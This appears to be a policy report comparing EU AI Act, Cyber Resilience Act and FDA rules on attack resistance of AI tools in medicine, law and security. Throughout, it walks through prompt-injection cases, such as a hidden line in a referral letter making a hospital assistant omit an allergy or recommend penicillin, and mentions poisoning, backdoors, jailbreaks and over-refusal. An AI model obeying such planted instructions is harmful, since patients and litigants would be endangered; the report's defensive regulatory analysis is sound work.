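The EU's AI Act applies to AI in every sector, but its main requirements on robustness and cybersecurity cover only high-risk systems and do not apply until December 2027. Article 6(1) classifies AI as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body. Article 6(2) adds AI for uses listed in Annex III.

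The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the most detailed account of both routes in May, in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In *Intentionality Unlocked*, European Partnership for Democracy expected the Commission to adopt the guidelines by the end of 2026. The EU's Court of Justice will have the final say even after the guidelines are final.

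Medical tools mostly fall under the product route. EU law, much like US law, defines a medical device by the medical purpose its manufacturer gives it. In 2017, in a case brought by the French industry body Snitem, the Court of Justice held that prescribing software was a medical device if it used a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. Under the current Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to class IIa or higher. Software in these classes requires an outside assessment and therefore meets both conditions of Article 6(1).

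The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, did not exempt device makers, who had hoped for relief. The question is settled, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices and IVDs Confirmed as High-Risk*. The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does let the Commission switch off particular requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further and make medical device law the main regime for medical AI, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*.

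The Omnibus also clarified what a safety component is. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Features that only assist users or improve efficiency don't meet the first test, but they can still meet the second. For example, the European Commission says that AI that tunes a household gas appliance to save fuel is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. The draft counts wrong outputs as failures and accepts that outside influences, which arguably include attacks, can cause them.

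Annex III covers only the uses it lists. Adding a human reviewer does not take a tool off the list. A provider can claim an exemption for a tool that, for example, performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment, unless the tool profiles people. Point 5(d) of the annex covers emergency triage. Under the European Commission's draft, software that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. If the software is a medical device, it may also be high-risk by the product route. Software that schedules appointments or estimates healing times for bed planning is not on the list.

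The EU approach to general chatbots is stricter than US practice. If a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Forbidding a use in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising promotes it. This could bring a general chatbot under Annex III, for example as a tool for judges. It would not so easily make the chatbot a medical device, because the AI Act does not widen the product laws that the first route depends on.

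### Why judges' tools are covered and lawyers' tools are not

Point 8(a) of Annex III covers AI that a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, will use to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to the facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. Because lawyers act for their clients and not for the court, the European Commission places tools for parties and their lawyers outside point 8(a), including tools that help attorneys prepare court filings. By the same logic, a court-appointed expert may be acting on the court's behalf, but an expert hired by a party is not.

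The distinction between judges' tools and lawyers' tools has little to do with exposure to attack, since an opponent can send hidden text to either a judge or a lawyer. It makes sense if the aim is to protect people from the power of the state, because a judge's ruling binds people who never chose the judge's software, whereas a client can change lawyers.

Not all of the courts' own tools are high-risk either. A tool that suggests how precedents apply to the facts of a case is high-risk, but a keyword search engine is not. Transcribing a hearing falls outside point 8(a), though summarising the key arguments for the judge may fall within it. The weakest example in the draft is a tool that builds a chronology from the evidence. The Commission excludes it because it considers that the tool only organises material, without analysing or evaluating it. But someone who hid an instruction in an exhibit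 could make such a tool omit a decisive event, and the judge would see nothing obviously missing from the timeline.

### When a security tool counts as a safety component

Annex III also lists safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under the Commission's draft, an AI tool qualifies only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and a member state has formally identified the operator as critical. A tool used solely for cybersecurity, such as one that keeps intruders out of a power grid, does not qualify.

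A fire alarm controller in a cloud data centre meets the first test, but AI that detects suspicious email addresses or unauthorised access does not. A tool that does both jobs is harder to classify. If a water company's software looks for signs of hacking and also stops a pump when pressure becomes dangerous, the second function could make the whole system high-risk.

The exclusion for cybersecurity applies only to critical infrastructure. Under the product route, the European Commission accepts that a security component can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people. Software that protects a lift's controls from tampering could therefore be high-risk, even though similar software for a power station's controls might not be.

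### Products under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which are software and hardware products whose intended or foreseeable use includes a connection to a device or network. The definition does not mention AI, but it covers an installed AI tool that reviews contracts as well as a router. The act applies only to products supplied commercially, so it does not cover a tool that a company builds solely for its own staff.

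The act covers online services only as part of a product. It extends to "remote data processing" if the manufacturer designed the remote software, or had it designed under its responsibility, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. For example, if a firm sells a desktop app that sends contracts to the firm's own server for analysis, the act covers both the app and the server software. The act generally does not cover a service that customers reach only through a browser, because there is no product for the remote processing to support. EU law addresses the security of many such services through the NIS2 Directive, which regulates organisations rather than products.

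This matters for language-model tools because many of them run in a browser, and even an installed app often relies on a hosted model that another company designed independently. On a natural reading of the definition, that model is not part of the toolmaker's product, even though the model is what follows the hidden instruction. The toolmaker still has to consider the risks that the connection brings to its own software.

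The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products that fall under the EU's medical device regulations, which already contain security requirements for software. A manufacturer that persuades regulators its app is not a medical device may therefore bring it under the act. If that app runs only in a browser, however, it may fall under neither set of rules.

Some security products belong to stricter classes of "important" products. Systems that collect and analyse security events are in the lower class, and intrusion detection systems are in the higher one. Whether a product belongs to one of these classes depends on its core function.

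### Placing the three test cases

| Tool | FDA device law | High-risk under the AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital assistant | Probably not a device if it only summarises text for clinicians and shows its sources | Yes, if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | Excluded if a medical device; otherwise covered if it is installed software |
| Contract reviewer | Not a device | No, when lawyers use it for clients | Covered if installed; generally not if it runs only in a browser |
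| Alert sorter | Not a device | No, if its purpose is solely cybersecurity | Covered if installed; possibly an "important" product |

The hospital assistant's legal status is the least certain of the three. In the US, its maker can argue that it displays medical information to a professional who can open the record. That argument weakens if the assistant reads scans or recommends drugs. In the EU, a tool that only stores and retrieves records is not a medical device, but one that selects what matters for a patient's treatment comes closer to the prescribing software in the Snitem case. The same assistant could therefore be unregulated in the US and a high-risk AI system in the EU.

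A buyer can also change a tool's class. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that changes a tool's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This could happen to a hospital that used the assistant's summaries to rank patients in its emergency department, or to a law firm whose partner sits as an arbitrator and uses the contract reviewer to interpret the disputed agreement.

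How the Cyber Resilience Act treats the alert sorter depends on how its maker builds and sells it. If the sorter collects and analyses the company's logs itself, it resembles the security systems in the lower "important" class. If it only ranks alerts raised by another product, its core function may differ enough to keep it in the ordinary class. If the security team uses it only through a browser, the act may not cover it, even though an intruder's false note about planned maintenance would work the same way as on the other versions.

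## Testing against attack in US medical device rules

A company that wants to sell an internet-connected medical device in the US has to show FDA how it will keep the device secure. The statute that requires this mentions neither AI nor testing. FDA provides the detail in guidance, which is not legally binding. The agency has named prompt injection as something to test for, but only in a discussion paper, which ranks below even draft guidance.

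### What the statute requires before sale

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it has applied to new submissions since March 29, 2023. The section, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, covers any "cyber device", which is a device with these three features:

1. It includes software that the applicant validated, installed or authorised.
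2. It can connect to the internet.
3. It has technological characteristics, also validated, installed or authorised by the applicant, that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

The FDA reads the second condition broadly in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its main guidance on the subject. A device meets the condition if it can connect by any means, even if its maker never intended it to connect. A tool that sends text to a hosted language model therefore meets the condition.

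The applicant must give FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, and a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components. The applicant must also maintain processes that provide "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". It must patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular schedule, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. Failing to maintain these processes or provide these patches is a prohibited act under the statute. Because the main duty concerns processes, a successful attack does not by itself prove that the company broke the law.

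Section 524B gives FDA two ways to demand testing, although it does not mention testing. Applicants must supply whatever information FDA requires to ensure that the device meets the cybersecurity requirements, and FDA can add requirements by regulation. The power to require information probably matters more from day to day, because a reviewer can use it to ask for test results. FDA's guidance describes what the agency generally considers necessary to comply with the section, so a company that ignores the guidance risks a slower review.

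A hidden instruction in a referral letter probably counts as a cybersecurity threat, since an outsider is deliberately changing what the device tells a physician. The section does not define "cybersecure", so a maker could argue that the instruction exploits the model's poor judgement and not a security flaw, but that argument looks weak. The patching duties fit prompt injection less well. They assume that the company can repair a vulnerability once it knows about it, but David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever fully repair this one. The word "unacceptable" lets a maker argue that the remaining weakness is acceptable because other controls limit the harm, and FDA then has to decide whether it agrees.

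### Threat models and security tests

FDA issued the current cybersecurity guidance on February 3, 2026, one day after new quality-system rules took effect. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes it as a Level 2 update, which FDA uses for minor changes and technical clarifications. The guidance therefore introduced no new AI policy, but it states that its security objectives apply to devices containing AI and to cloud services. Unlike section 524B, it also covers devices with no network connection and devices that companies can sell without a premarket submission.

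The work starts with a threat model, a structured description of who or what could compromise the device, how, and what would stop them. FDA wants it to cover the whole system around the device, including suppliers, hospital networks and software updates. The agency advises makers to assume that an adversary controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay the data on it. A maker that applied the same assumption to the documents a language model reads would treat every letter from outside as possibly hostile.

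Device makers usually rate a safety risk by combining the severity of a harm with its probability. FDA considers this unsuitable for security, because past data cannot show how likely somebody is to attack. It asks makers to assess exploitability instead, meaning whether someone could use the weakness, and it accepts a worst-case assumption. A maker that follows the guidance therefore cannot rate the risk from hidden instructions as low because no published study or case identifies a patient injured by one.

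The FDA illustrates the difference with a software fault that clinicians might occasionally trigger by accident. The manufacturer may reasonably accept that risk, but an attacker who finds the fault can trigger it continuously. Similarly, a hospital might tolerate an assistant that omits an allergy once in ten thousand summaries, but a hidden instruction could cause that omission every time anyone summarises a particular patient's records.

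The guidance also covers unintended failures. FDA prefers "threat surface" to "attack surface" because not every threat is an attack. Under this approach, a maker should plan for both the intruder's hidden line and the nurse's innocent note about leaving out the allergy list.

FDA recommends that makers consider four kinds of security testing for the submission:

- Tests of security requirements show that the maker implemented each requirement.
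- Threat mitigation tests show that the controls work against the threats in the threat model.
- Vulnerability tests include misuse cases, chains of small weaknesses, scans for known flaws and a search of the code for built-in passwords. They also include fuzz testing, in which software feeds the device large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs.
- In penetration tests, skilled testers try to find and exploit weaknesses as an attacker would.

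A penetration test report should give the scope, duration, methods and findings of the test, and describe the testers' expertise and their independence from the developers. If an outside firm did the work, FDA asks for the firm's original report. The maker should explain any decision not to fix a finding, and should repeat the testing after release, for example once a year.

These testing recommendations do not mention prompt injection or set a pass mark. Whether anyone tests for prompt injection depends largely on the threat model. If the maker lists instructions hidden in outside documents as a threat, it has to show that its controls work against them. Otherwise, the other tests may well miss such instructions unless a penetration tester thinks to try them.

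### The link to quality-system rules

Every device maker must also run a quality system. Since February 2, 2026, FDA's Quality Management System Regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers, so the standard, which is voluntary elsewhere, is legally binding for devices in the US. The standard requires makers to manage risk and to validate their designs, including software, by showing that the product can do what the maker intends. The design requirements apply to devices automated with software in every risk class.

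FDA writes that, to meet these duties, makers "may need to establish cybersecurity risk management and validation processes, where appropriate". FDA can therefore cite a binding regulation when it criticises a maker that never considered attacks, but the regulation does not specify an attack test.

The timing also limits its effect. Most AI-enabled devices that FDA has authorised went through the 510(k) pathway, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This pathway requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. FDA does not judge compliance with the quality-system rules when it decides on equivalence, but it does look at what the quality system produced, such as risk assessments and test reports, as evidence of how well the device resists attack.

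### AI threats in the 2025 draft

FDA went into more detail on AI in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from January of that year. It lists seven AI risks that an attacker could cause or worsen. Four are familiar attacks: data poisoning, model evasion, data leakage, and model inversion and stealing (inferring a model's details or copying it). The draft also lists three problems that are less obviously attacks:

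- Overfitting: deliberately tying a model too closely to particular data, so that it copes badly with changed patient data.
- Model bias: manipulating training data to create or worsen a bias, or planting a backdoor that triggers biased behaviour later.
- Performance drift: shifting the input data over time so that the model's predictions get worse.

Overfitting, bias and drift usually happen without an attacker. By including them, the FDA asks device makers to consider that someone might cause them on purpose. This is reasonable, but it blurs the line between a security test and an ordinary accuracy test.

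FDA's list of examples does not include prompt injection or jailbreaks, but a maker cannot treat the list as complete. The omission probably reflects the devices FDA knew best. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the agency's earlier work on AI largely concerned predictive and adaptive systems, which don't follow instructions in the text they process.

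The draft asks makers to cover AI in the security documents they already file. It asks them to do at least fuzz testing and penetration testing, and to explain why their testing suits the model's risks. They should also describe how an attack on the AI could affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and what protects the data, such as access controls, encryption and the removal of patients' identities.

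Some of the suggested defences work poorly for a tool that reads letters. FDA suggests countering evasion with strict checks that inputs conform to expected patterns. Such checks can reject an impossible blood pressure, but a referral letter has no fixed pattern, and a hidden instruction can be written in grammatical English. Fuzz testing with malformed input may never produce such an instruction for the same reason. FDA suggests countering poisoning with cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. But if the intruder edited the letter on the outside clinic's computer before the clinic computed the hash, the code would match and the hospital would accept the letter as genuine.

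The FDA also suggests adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks to help it resist them. The agency warns that this can reduce accuracy and asks makers to explain how they handled the trade-off. Toolmakers that rent a hosted model usually can't use this defence.

The document is still a draft, and FDA lists it for completion in the fiscal year ending September 2027. In February 2026 the agency also recognised CR515, a report on these threats by AAMI, a standards body for medical technology. Makers can cite recognised documents like this in their submissions but do not have to follow them.

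### A grid for rating risk

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, deals directly with generative AI. FDA says on its web page for the paper that the document does not propose policy changes or communicate what evidence the agency expects in submissions. The paper also leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses.

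It begins with a grid for rating the risk of a software function. One axis measures how independently the function acts. The levels, from least to most independent, are giving information, directing someone's action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

In FDA examples reported by Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only provides information. For software that acts without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because a mistake with the stroke treatment would do more harm.

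FDA would look at what an output does, whatever its wording. Hall Render explains that an output can direct action without words such as "recommend" or "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. A conversation can also shift from information to instructions over several turns. Patient-facing tools may rank as higher risk because patients often cannot check the output. For tools that decide whether someone needs urgent care, FDA is considering both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals, since sending everyone to the emergency department is also harmful.

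The grid does not yet determine what a maker has to do. Covington points out that FDA has not explained how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices, or how much scrutiny would apply in each region.

Neither axis measures exposure to attack. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the standard for safety risk management, treating less oversight as a higher probability of harm. FDA's cybersecurity guidance rejects this kind of reasoning for attacks. A tool that reads letters from any clinic in the country could sit in the same place on the grid as one that reads only its own hospital's laboratory results, although an outsider could attack the first far more easily. A maker would still need the separate threat model to identify the difference.

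### Ten benchmark elements

FDA compares one form of testing to the training and assessment of physicians. A maker cannot test a generative tool on every possible input, so it tests a range of competencies, as a medical board does because it cannot test a doctor on every possible patient. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the paper as saying that FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device" and not the foundation model alone. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, explains that prompts, document retrieval, guardrails and the user interface all affect how a device performs. They also affect security, since the same model may be far more exposed to attack in a tool that fetches outside documents.

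The first stage is benchmarking, or testing the device outside clinical care with defined, reusable tests. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a maker would choose among them according to the device's use and risk.

| Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| S.1 Safety-critical recognition | Whether the device spots emergencies in time, without false reassurance or needless escalation |
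| S.2 Scope and boundaries | Resistance to adversarial prompts, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and drift out of scope; over-refusal also fails |
| S.3 Uncertainty | Whether it defers to clinicians and avoids false confidence |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions and special populations |
| E.2 Gathering information | Follow-up questions and conclusions reached too early |
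| E.3 Quantities | Doses, unit conversions and implausible values |
| E.4 Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language and users' overreliance |
| R.1 Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases, changes in input order and long conversations |
| R.2 Subgroups | Performance across demographics, dialects, accents and literacy levels |
| A.1 Agents | Safe planning, recognising tool errors and human checks before irreversible actions |

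The name of R.1 is misleading for readers interested in attacks, since R.1 mostly concerns ordinary variation, such as two users phrasing the same question differently. A device could do well on R.1 and still have poor adversarial robustness, because an attacker searches for phrasings that make it fail.

S.2 covers attacks more directly, but its title, "scope maintenance and boundary adherence", suggests failures in which somebody persuades a device to act outside its intended purpose, such as a diabetes app giving legal advice. The hospital assistant that omits an allergy has not obviously left its scope, since it is still summarising records, though badly. If testers counted only answers outside the assistant's purpose, they could miss the most dangerous attack on it. FDA's mention of prompt injection supports a wider reading, which any future guidance would need to make explicit.

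Counting over-refusal as a failure is a good idea because otherwise a maker could do well on security by building a device that refuses anything unusual. Clinical letters, like contracts, are full of legitimate instructions, such as "stop warfarin before surgery". An assistant might drop these from its summaries without refusing anything, so testers would have to compare the summaries with the original letters.

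FDA's suggested methods are meant to reduce the risk that makers will judge their own devices too generously. Acceptance criteria would be set before testing, and the answers would be judged by experts, or another language model, independent of both the maker and the model's developer. Innolitics also reports that FDA recognises problems with public benchmarks, including the chance that a model has already seen the questions in training. Wilson Sonsini notes that FDA seeks comment on a possible remedy, which is to have qualified third parties keep test datasets secret. Secrecy would be especially useful for attack tests, since a developer can train a model to resist a published list of attacks without making it resist new ones.

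Lenz argues that acceptance criteria should come from the maker's design requirements, and that FDA's paper skips the more basic step of explaining how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary. If the assistant follows 2% of hidden instructions in a prompt injection test, the maker has to decide whether that is good enough for a tool that can hide an allergy, and the paper does not explain how.

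### Clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not predict how a device performs with real users, so FDA would add a second stage called clinical confirmation. The options, in rising order of rigour, are:

1. running the device on past patients' data;
2. running it alongside normal care with its outputs hidden from clinicians;
3. having trained actors play patients;
4. having clinicians judge its work on real cases;
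5. conducting a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

FDA does not think every device would need a prospective study.

Most of these methods would reveal little about attacks. Real letters seldom contain hidden instructions, so an assistant could process thousands of old records without encountering one unless researchers planted some. Tests with actors are more promising, because an actor could play the patient who hides earlier opioid prescriptions. Wilson Sonsini notes that FDA may also want to assess the clinician and the AI together for some uses. Researchers could plant instructions in such a test to measure how often physicians catch a bad summary, which the published experiments did not measure.

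FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if makers monitored their devices more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which builds such devices for clients, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch captures only one version of a model at one moment. Lenz observes that FDA has been reluctant to do this in practice, despite suggesting it before. The case for it is weaker for attacks than for drift, which affects many patients and gradually shows up in the data. A targeted attack may affect only one patient, and clinicians who review a sample of summaries would probably miss it.

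Comments on the paper closed on October 19, 2026. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA intends the consultation to inform future guidance, but Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. Covington also notes that FDA developed its policy on earlier AI devices through individual decisions before writing it down. For instance, FDA approved the first advance plans for software changes around 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them. Reviewers could similarly start asking for S.2-style evidence before any guidance recommends it.

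### What the hospital assistant's maker would file

Suppose the hospital assistant also recommends antibiotics, and physicians have no practical way to check the basis for its advice, so the FDA treats it as a device. The hidden line in the referral letter leads the assistant to recommend penicillin for a patient who is allergic to the drug.

The assistant is a cyber device because it is software that connects to the internet and outsiders could attack it. If a similar device is already on the market, the maker will probably submit a 510(k). Otherwise, it may need a De Novo request, the route for a new type of device. In either case, section 524B requires the maker to file its vulnerability plan, its software bill of materials and any other security information FDA requires. The quality-system rules also require it to manage risks and validate the software. On the wording of these rules alone,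 the maker could comply without ever testing the assistant on a letter that contains a hidden instruction, but it would be relying on the FDA reviewer not to ask about such a test.

If the maker follows the 2026 guidance, it includes the outside clinic's letters in its threat model and treats both intruders and patients as possible attackers. It hires penetration testers and gives them enough access to plant text where it could appear in real letters, including white text and text inside scanned images. It reports which attacks worked and which weaknesses it decided not to fix. FDA also recommends analyzing attacks that could harm several patients at once. For the assistant, these would include planting a false document in the reference material it uses for every patient.

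The maker may want to deal with the remaining risk by telling physicians to check the allergy list. FDA calls this risk transfer, and considers it appropriate only when the maker has assessed the risk and explained it properly. It also advises makers to consider testing whether users can follow the instructions. A warning would be a weak control if physicians with ten minutes per patient never opened the list.

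The 2025 draft does not name prompt injection, so it would help little with the hidden line. It would help more with the reference store, where the maker could follow FDA's suggestions on checking data and detecting anomalies.

The assistant would rank high on the discussion paper's grid because it directs action and its errors can kill. An S.2 test of it could use two versions of the same letter, one with the intruder's hidden line about leaving out the allergy and the other with a genuine instruction from the clinic never to give the patient penicillin. The maker would have to show that, across many letters, the assistant reliably ignores the hidden line and reports the clinic's instruction, though no US rule yet requires this test.

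## Robustness and cybersecurity requirements in European law

The EU has written a duty to resist attacks into law, whereas the FDA recommends attack testing in guidance that does not bind device makers. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and lists kinds of attack that providers may have to address. But the article will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and most of the technical standards meant to define how much resistance is enough are unfinished.

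### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the article's full text in five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. It mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, although the phrase "any other relevant performance metrics" could include it.

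Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. A hospital could therefore learn how often the assistant summarises ordinary letters correctly without learning how often it follows instructions hidden in a letter.

Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise from dealing with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups. For instance, ordinary software could copy the allergy list from the patient's record into every summary, whatever the model writes, which would protect against both model errors and hidden instructions.

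Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity. A system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these problems:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components;
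- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

Paragraph 5 very probably covers prompt injection, although its list does not name it. The general duty to resist attacks by third parties does not depend on the list, and a line planted to make the assistant omit an allergy is an input designed to make the model make a mistake. A provider that breaches these requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

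### Innocent and hostile instructions

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) compared the article's wording with machine-learning research. They conclude that robustness in the Act concerns unintended causes of failure, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate ones. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, so what they call adversarial robustness mostly falls under cybersecurity in the Act.

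The AI Act's split between robustness and cybersecurity dates from the Commission's first draft. An expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, on which the Act draws, had treated resistance to attack as part of technical robustness, and one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) still follows that usage. The EU's Cybersecurity Act further blurs the distinction because its definition of cybersecurity includes accidental threats. Even so, under the AI Act, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act can count as proof of compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them.

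The distinction works badly for prompt injection, although it separates a worn-out sensor from a stolen password reasonably well. If the assistant follows the nurse's innocent note about the allergy list, the failure falls under paragraph 4, but if an intruder plants the same words in a referral letter, it falls under paragraph 5, even though the model receives identical text. The maker cannot know in advance who will write such a line, and the hospital may never find out.

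The two paragraphs also seem to require different levels of protection. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors but only "resilient" against attackers. Nolte and colleagues infer that the robustness requirement is slightly stricter, perhaps because providers have more control over errors than over outsiders. That reason doesn't fit the nurse's note, since the maker controls neither the nurse nor the intruder. Read literally, the Act may require more protection against the nurse's innocent note than against the intruder's planted one, even though an intruder can keep rewording a line until it works. A sensible maker would ignore the distinction and test the assistant on both.

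The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also hard to apply. A litigant is entitled to file documents with a court, and a patient is entitled to hand over old letters, so the phrase fits them only if "unauthorised" refers to altering the tool's output and not to supplying the document. Jailbreaks are harder to classify, because the person typing may be a physician whom the hospital has authorised to use the assistant. Nolte and colleagues consider jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, but they don't resolve whether an authorised user can be an unauthorised third party.

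### What "appropriate" leaves open

Providers have to judge what is appropriate by the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Act allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues think this is realistic, because nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers adapt to defences. One successful injection would therefore not prove a breach of the Act, much as under section 524B in the US.

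The reference to the state of the art could still make the duty hard to meet. A maker that kept using a 2024 model would struggle to argue that the model's resistance to attack was appropriate if newer models at a similar price followed far fewer hidden instructions. The appropriate level of resistance changes over time, so a maker has to reassess it after the product goes on sale.

An outside body will review the maker's judgement for some products. If the hospital assistant is a medical device that needs outside assessment, the body that assesses it will also check it against Article 15. A company that sells a legal research tool to judges will assess the tool itself because, among the listed uses, the Act currently provides outside assessment only for biometric systems.

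Nolte and colleagues found that the Act leaves several other terms undefined:

- "Robustness" and "accuracy" have no definition, and accuracy could mean the share of correct answers or good performance more generally.
- "Lifecycle" may or may not mean the same as "lifetime", which appears elsewhere in the Act.
- "Consistent" performance could mean low variation over time, but the Act does not set an acceptable amount.
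- "Vulnerability" has no definition, although paragraph 5 distinguishes vulnerabilities of the system from those specific to AI.
- "Model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning.

One proposed test for whether a vulnerability is specific to AI is to imagine replacing the AI model with a program that follows fixed, human-written rules. If the vulnerability disappears, it was specific to AI. The hidden line is clearly an AI-specific attack by this test, because a program that copies the allergy field into a summary would not react to an instruction in a letter.

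The meaning of "model flaws" matters for prompt injection because a model that obeys a hidden instruction is doing what its developer trained it to do, so it has no bug in the ordinary sense. Nolte and colleagues would read the term as covering any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. A model's inability to separate instructions from data could then count as a flaw, and a provider could not dismiss it as normal behaviour.

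They also point out that paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, whereas paragraph 4 also requires organisational measures. The omission is awkward because some useful defences are organisational, such as having a second person check summaries of letters from unfamiliar clinics. Deployers do have organisational duties elsewhere in the Act.

### Where the article fits research badly

Researchers usually test models, but the Act regulates whole systems. Nolte and colleagues would have providers assess each component separately and then combine the results. They acknowledge that components can depend on each other, and for prompt injection this dependence can decide the outcome. Suppose a filter screens letters before the model reads them. The chance that a hidden instruction succeeds is

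$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{filter misses it}) \times P(\text{model follows it} \mid \text{filter missed it})$$

If the filter misses 10% of hidden instructions and the model, tested alone, follows 10% of all such instructions, the combined failure rate is 1% only if the two failures are independent. If the wordings that get past the filter are the same ones the model follows, the rate is 10%. Measuring the actual rate requires testing the complete tool.

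The choice of metric can matter just as much. Researchers often measure robustness by how much accuracy falls when they alter the inputs:

$$\text{loss} = \text{accuracy on normal inputs} - \text{accuracy on altered inputs}$$

Article 15 of the EU AI Act lets providers choose how to measure robustness, and that choice can change which model ranks higher. In an experiment by Clusmann and colleagues with cancer images, an attack reduced the share of cancers that Claude 3 Opus found from 65% to 30%, and the share that Claude 3.5 Sonnet found from 83% to 43%. Opus was more robust by percentage points lost (35 against 40), but Sonnet was more robust by the share of its original accuracy that it kept (52% against 46%). Sonnet also found more cancers under attack. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks whichever metric makes its product look best.

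Paragraph 4 also contains a rule on feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, but it covers only systems that keep learning after sale. Most language-model tools do not learn during use, yet they can still produce loops. If the hospital files the assistant's summary in the patient's record and the assistant reads it at the next visit, an omitted allergy can carry over into later summaries. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers may have to address such loops anyway under the general accuracy requirement in paragraph 1.

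### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

Article 15 was due to apply from August 2, 2026 to listed uses, and a year later to AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus postponed both dates. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), Parliament voted for the text on June 16, 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, approved it on June 29. The European Union published the text, dated July 8, in its Official Journal on July 24, and it entered into force on July 27.

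| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for delegated acts that may limit overlapping requirements |
| December 2, 2027 | Article 15 applies to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as judges' research tools |
| August 2, 2028 | Article 15 applies to AI that is high-risk under product law, such as many medical devices |
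| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Emergency triage software can be high-risk by both routes. Under the Omnibus, the maker of such software should follow the product procedure for assessment, but the article on dates has no rule for this case. A cautious maker would plan for December 2027.

Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply need not comply unless their design changes significantly. A system counts as already on the market if the provider sold the first unit of that type and model before then. If a maker sold its first hospital assistant in June 2028, it could keep selling the same version to other hospitals for years without meeting Article 15. Replacing the foundation model would probably count as a significant change, so the maker could have a reason to delay moving to a model that resists attacks better.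 For public authorities, such as courts, the exemption ends in 2030.

### Which standards exist

A harmonised standard could specify much of what "appropriate" leaves open. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write these standards at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether a standard reflects the law. Companies gain the presumption of compliance only once the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

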